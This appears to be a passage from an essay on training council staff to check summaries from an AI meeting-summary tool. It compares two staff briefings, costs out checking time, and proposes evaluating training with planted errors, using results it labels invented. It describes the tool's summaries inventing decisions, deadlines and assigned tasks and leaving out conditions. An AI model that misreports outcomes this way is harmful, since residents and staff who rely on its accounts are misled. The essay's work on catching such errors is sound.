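The summary contains all three faults on Microsoft's list. The committee did not decide to build anything, "before the summer" was one councillor's wish, and nobody gave her the job. The summary also leaves out the planning permission. If it goes on the council's website, Marta may tell the parent in a wheelchair that the ramp is on its way.

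The council could prepare its staff with a reassuring briefing, aimed only at preventing disappointment:

> Our new AI tool will send you a summary after every meeting. It will save you a lot of time, but it isn't perfect. Like any new colleague, it will sometimes get a detail wrong, and it is improving all the time. If something looks odd, you can always check the recording. Please be patient with it, and tell us what you think in our monthly survey.

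Or it could use a correction briefing:

> Our new AI tool will draft a summary after every meeting. The drafts sometimes turn a suggestion into a decision, add a deadline, or assign somebody a job that nobody gave them. They can also leave out an objection or a condition. Before a summary goes out, the clerk listens to the recording for every agenda item that led to a decision, a date, a sum of money or a task. The clerk then corrects the draft, adds anything important that is missing, and signs it. We ask that you don't forward unsigned drafts. If you find an error later, you can email the clerk with the sentence and the time in the recording. The clerk will send a corrected version to everyone who received the old one and report the error to the supplier.

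| | Reassuring briefing | Correction briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors | "A detail wrong" | Invented decisions, deadlines and tasks; missing objections and conditions |
| When to open the recording | If something looks odd | Before the summary goes out, for each item with a decision, date, sum or task |
| Who signs off | Nobody | The clerk |
| How to report an error | A monthly survey | An email to the clerk, who corrects the summary, resends it and tells the supplier |

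The reassuring briefing is honest, and it might well keep people using the tool. But "a detail wrong" suggests a misspelt name, and the faulty summary misreports the outcome of the whole discussion. The correction briefing describes almost exactly what happened to the ramp. It is also closer to the concrete advice on checking that people told Kelley and colleagues they wanted.

The advice on when to open the recording matters even more. Committees often agree to build things, so the ramp doesn't look odd, and a clerk given the reassuring briefing has no reason to check it. A clerk given the correction briefing checks because the draft mentions a decision, and also listens to the discussion around it, which is the only way to learn about the planning permission.

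The sign-off puts Ng and Ng's test into practice, but having the clerk's name on the summary also makes the clerk the obvious person to blame, even if the tool makes the same mistake every week. Reporting errors to the supplier helps only if somebody there has to act on the reports. The council could write that into the contract, along with a right to stop paying if the tool doesn't improve. A monthly survey gives the supplier much less to work with, because by the time it arrives, few people will remember which sentence was wrong. Marta may also have passed on the news about the ramp weeks earlier.

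The correction briefing costs more. Suppose the clerk needs 45 minutes to write up a meeting by hand, or 5 minutes to read the AI draft and 2 minutes to check each item against the recording:

*minutes saved = 45 − 5 − (2 × items to check)*

With 10 items, the tool saves 20 minutes, but with 20 items it saves nothing. If the supplier added links from each sentence to the right moment in the recording, and a check took only 1 minute, the tool would save time on any meeting with fewer than 40 items. So whether the clerk can check every item and still save time depends partly on the supplier. The council also has to keep its recordings at least until the clerk has signed, or the correction briefing is useless.

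Nobody has tested either briefing, and the correction briefing could fail, for example if a busy clerk signs without listening. It is also rather gloomy, and staff might reasonably wonder why the council bought the tool. If the tool does turn out to save time, the council could include the reassuring briefing's line about that while keeping all the instructions.

### What a programme should report

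A satisfaction survey would probably favour the reassuring briefing. To find out whether staff have become more competent or just more patient, the council needs to know how many errors were there to be found. The trainer can plant known errors in practice summaries, give staff the recordings, and report five results:

- Errors found: the share of the planted errors that staff noticed. Omissions need a separate count because they are harder to notice.
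- Errors repaired: the share for which the final text matches the recording. Deleting a false decision without adding the real one is only half a repair.
- Correct statements wrongly rejected: the share of accurate statements that staff deleted, changed or marked as false.
- Time spent: the minutes per summary, including the time it takes to find the right part of the recording.
- Continued use: the share of staff who still choose to use the tool some months later, and how many of them still check its summaries.

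The invented results below are for four groups of staff. Each group worked through practice summaries containing 100 errors and 900 correct statements.

| | Errors found | Errors repaired | Correct statements wrongly rejected | Minutes per summary | Still using the tool after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 30 | 24 | 27 | 8 | 60% |
| Reassuring briefing | 30 | 24 | 27 | 8 | 80% |
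| "Don't trust the AI" | 60 | 35 | 225 | 25 | 40% |
| Correction briefing | 65 | 58 | 36 | 25 | 70% |

If the council judged the briefings only by continued use, it would choose the reassuring one, even though residents would get as many errors as with no briefing. The distrust briefing would look almost as good as the correction briefing if the council counted only the errors found, even though 225 correct statements were rejected and 25 errors were found but not repaired.

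The time column shows that both careful groups spent about three times as long on each summary as the other two, so part of their advantage may come from the extra minutes rather than from anything they learned. A trainer could test this by giving another group the same 25 minutes and no briefing. If that group did as well as the one with the correction briefing, the council should give its clerks more time instead of paying for training.

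Continued use is the hardest of the five to interpret. If the council requires everyone to use the tool, a figure of 100% doesn't measure tolerance. A fall can be good news if clerks have stopped using the tool for disciplinary hearings, where one invented sentence could do serious harm, but still use it for routine meetings. The trainer should therefore ask people who stopped why they did, and repeat the test with planted errors after a few months in case those who still use the tool have stopped checking.

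Article 4 doesn't require the council to collect any of this. Before the amendment, the Commission advised that organisations could keep an internal record of their training, and the current version is less demanding. An attendance list would probably be enough for that record, though it wouldn't show whether the clerks would catch the error in the summary about the ramp.
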